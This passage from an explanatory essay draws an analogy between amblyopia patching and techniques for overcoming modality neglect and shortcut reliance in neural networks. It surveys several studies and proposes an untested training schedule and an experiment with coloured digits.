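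The gain lasts, but it reverses which connection dominates instead of balancing the two. That suits the arm, because each side of the spinal cord should respond mainly to the opposite side of the brain. In vision, it would be reverse amblyopia. The gain lasts partly because Sohn and Sanger chose to end the block only once the weaker connection had become the stronger one. They acknowledge that the model explains neither critical periods nor inverse occlusion.

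Sohn and Sanger compare their model with an older theory, BCM, in which a neuron adjusts how easily its connections strengthen. If one eye is closed and later reopened, a BCM neuron drifts back to using both eyes. They regard this as a weakness because the theory then can't explain why a deficit lasts.

*Active efficient coding explains the development of binocular vision* (Eckmann, Klimmasch and colleagues, 2020) simulates glasses but not patching. Its model learns to point and focus two eyes while learning to encode what they see. When the researchers made one eye farsighted, the model began to suppress the centre of that eye's view. After they corrected the focus, the model recovered if its neurons could still change which patterns they responded to, but suppression persisted if the researchers froze those patterns.

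Kleinman and colleagues' split-image network did not recover in this way, even though its weights could still change. The training objective may explain the difference. Eckmann and colleagues' model has to encode both eyes' images, so neglecting one leaves an error to correct. A classifier has almost no error left once it can identify the object from half the image.

Kleinman and colleagues warn that training separate networks for text and images and joining them later may produce a model that can't combine the two, so they recommend training on both from the start. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) supports this with the finding that the longer a model trained on language alone before images were added, the less active its visual pathway became. This is evidence about how to prevent a model from neglecting an input, and it doesn't show that covering the dominant input later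 would reverse the neglect.

### Finding the dominant channel by intervention

An eye doctor can find the weaker eye by testing each eye alone, but it is harder to predict which input dominates in a model. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), models that answer questions about pictures tend to neglect the picture, while models that control robots tend to neglect the written instruction. A developer who always covered the text would, in a robot, be covering the input that the model already tends to neglect.

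A strong correlation in the data doesn't settle the matter either. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, check whether a text classifier really uses a suspected shortcut:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that can detect the pattern in any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
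3. Another language model edits a pattern out of real examples while trying to preserve their meaning.
4. The researchers measure how far the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the label linked to the pattern.

This was tried on two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, that judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests, but BERT used only nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither relied on the pattern that paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though the odds of its label were ten times as high when it was present. On film reviews, none of the 13 patterns that could be tested had a detectable effect.

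Retraining the last layer did not always fix a confirmed shortcut. For BERT, it raised worst-group accuracy on toxic comments from 59.0% to 71.8%. On the sentence task, it lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making the classifier more robust.

The method can find only patterns that a short program can detect. Edits can also change more than intended, and when several patterns occur together, the method usually removes them all. The measured effect may therefore overstate the influence of any one pattern.

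Removing a cue can also understate how much a model relies on it. If both channels carry the answer, the model may use the weaker one when the dominant one is removed, so its prediction hardly changes. A conflict test avoids this by giving the channels different answers and counting how often the prediction matches each. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* uses this kind of test to measure neglect.

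*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) expresses a shortcut's strength as the change in an answer's log-odds when only the shortcut is edited. Suppose a model sorts biographies into nurses and surgeons, and women make up 80% of the nurses but 20% of the surgeons in its training data. Under the paper's assumptions, changing "he" to "she" multiplies the odds of "nurse" by 16. A biography whose other details favour neither job would go from a 20% chance of "nurse" to 80%.

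The same edits can correct a model's predictions without changing its weights. Matton and colleagues make a version of each text for every value of the shortcut, then average the model's predictions, which gives 50% in this example. Across six language models and two classification tasks, the results were often close to those from training on balanced data. The developer has to know the shortcut but doesn't have to cover it, and the correction lasts as long as the developer keeps averaging.

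### A proposed training schedule

The proposed schedule below adapts clinical practice to a model that will continue to train. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the doses are guesses.

1. Make sure the weaker channel's data are good, then train a separate model on that channel alone. If this model does badly, covering the dominant channel is unlikely to help. The order follows *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult*, in which doctors provide a clear image before they correct the imbalance between the eyes.
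2. Use a conflict test to identify the dominant channel. Decide whether the finished model should keep using it.
3. Cover the dominant channel in about a sixth of the training examples, since two hours is roughly a sixth of a child's waking day. Blank or blur a useful channel, but swap the values of a shortcut. If the weaker channel stops improving too soon, cover about half of the examples, much as a doctor might move from two hours of patching to six.
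4. Regularly test the covered channel alone, and compare it with a copy of the model saved before treatment. Reduce the dose if a useful channel gets worse. For a shortcut, watch overall accuracy and reliance on other shortcuts instead.
5. Reduce the covering gradually. The evidence for tapering in children is weak, but it costs little in training.
6. Train on ordinary data with nothing covered, then repeat the conflict test several times. If reliance returns, resume covering at a low dose, or go back to the last good copy and freeze its weights.

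The first step should check whether the weaker channel can supply the answer, not whether it adds anything to the dominant one. *Taming Visual Neglect* (2026) shows that forcing a model to attend to images lowered its performance when the images added little to the text. But the same images could still be valuable if the text later became misleading.

Monitoring each channel separately matters even for methods that leave both visible. *AIM* (2025) compares each channel in a joint model with a model trained on that channel alone. In its example, ordinary joint training harmed video but not sound. An earlier rebalancing method improved video but made sound worse, which a single score for the whole model could have hidden.

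### An experiment to decide between the positions

A developer can copy one trained model and give each copy a different treatment, whereas a doctor can't both patch and not patch the same child. A deciding experiment could use handwritten digits, with each digit always shown in its own colour during training. One branch of the network would receive the colour and another a grey image of the digit, so that researchers could cover or rebalance either input.

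The researchers would first train ten networks in the ordinary way, then make nine copies of each for these treatments:

- No cover, with the same amount of further training.
- Random cover, which blanks either colour or shape in a third of the examples.
- Targeted blanking of colour in a third of the examples, with an abrupt end.
- Targeted blanking that falls steadily from two thirds of the examples to none, so that the total dose is the same.
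- Two further versions, one abrupt and one tapered, that swap colours between examples instead of blanking them.
- Rebalancing, with a separate loss for each branch and both channels visible.
- Last-layer retraining on a small set of digits whose colours don't predict the answer.
- Training the whole network on that same set, to separate the effect of the balanced data from the effect of changing only the last layer.

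Every copy would then train on the original coloured digits, with nothing covered and no extra losses, for as long as the original training. This follow-up should use a constant learning rate, because a rate that fell towards zero could make even a temporary gain look lasting. It should also include ordinary weight decay, which can bring the old solution back.

The researchers would need to measure ability and reliance separately, like acuity and suppression in children. To measure ability, they could fit a simple classifier to the shape branch's features. To measure reliance, they could show digits in the wrong colour and record D, the percentage of predictions that follow the colour. They should also track accuracy on ordinary coloured digits and on colour alone. The share of the gain that lasts is then

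gain kept = (D without cover − D with treatment, after follow-up) / (the same difference at the end of treatment)

If D stays at 90% without cover, and treatment lowers it to 40% before it climbs back to 65%, half the gain remains. To compare abrupt and tapered endings, the researchers should measure D at the same training step in both. This avoids the weakness in PEDIG's comparison, which could leave out vision lost during the taper.

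The positions predict different results.

| Position | End of treatment | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the dominant channel | Targeted cover improves shape features more than random cover or rebalancing | Most of the fall in D remains |
| Rebalance both channels | Separate losses match targeted cover, with less harm to the dominant channel | The gain outlasts that from covering |
| Change only how features are used | Shape features were already good, and last-layer retraining lowers D as much as any treatment | Covering has no lasting advantage |
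| The dominant channel always returns | Any treatment may work | D rises to the level without cover, perhaps later after a taper |

Going by the earlier experiments with boxes and squares, blanking will probably leave D high even if it improves the shape features. Swapping should lower D more, but those experiments give little indication of how long the improvement would last.

Varying the length of the cover would provide another test. Sohn and Sanger's model predicts that the gain lasts only if the weaker channel overtakes the stronger one before the cover comes off. The two-weight model has no such threshold. Without noise or weight decay, and with one signal three times the size of the other, it keeps nine tenths of the weaker channel's gain however short the cover was. Researchers could end the cover at several values of D, from 80% down to 20%, and see whether the gains suddenly start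 to last near 50%.

The researchers should repeat the experiment on a second dataset in which sound and video are both reliable, where success means using both. They should also compare networks trained from scratch with pretrained ones, and early treatment with late. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that one kind of training leads video models to stop using the video unless a penalty begins before the shortcut forms, so even if late treatment fails, early treatment might still work.
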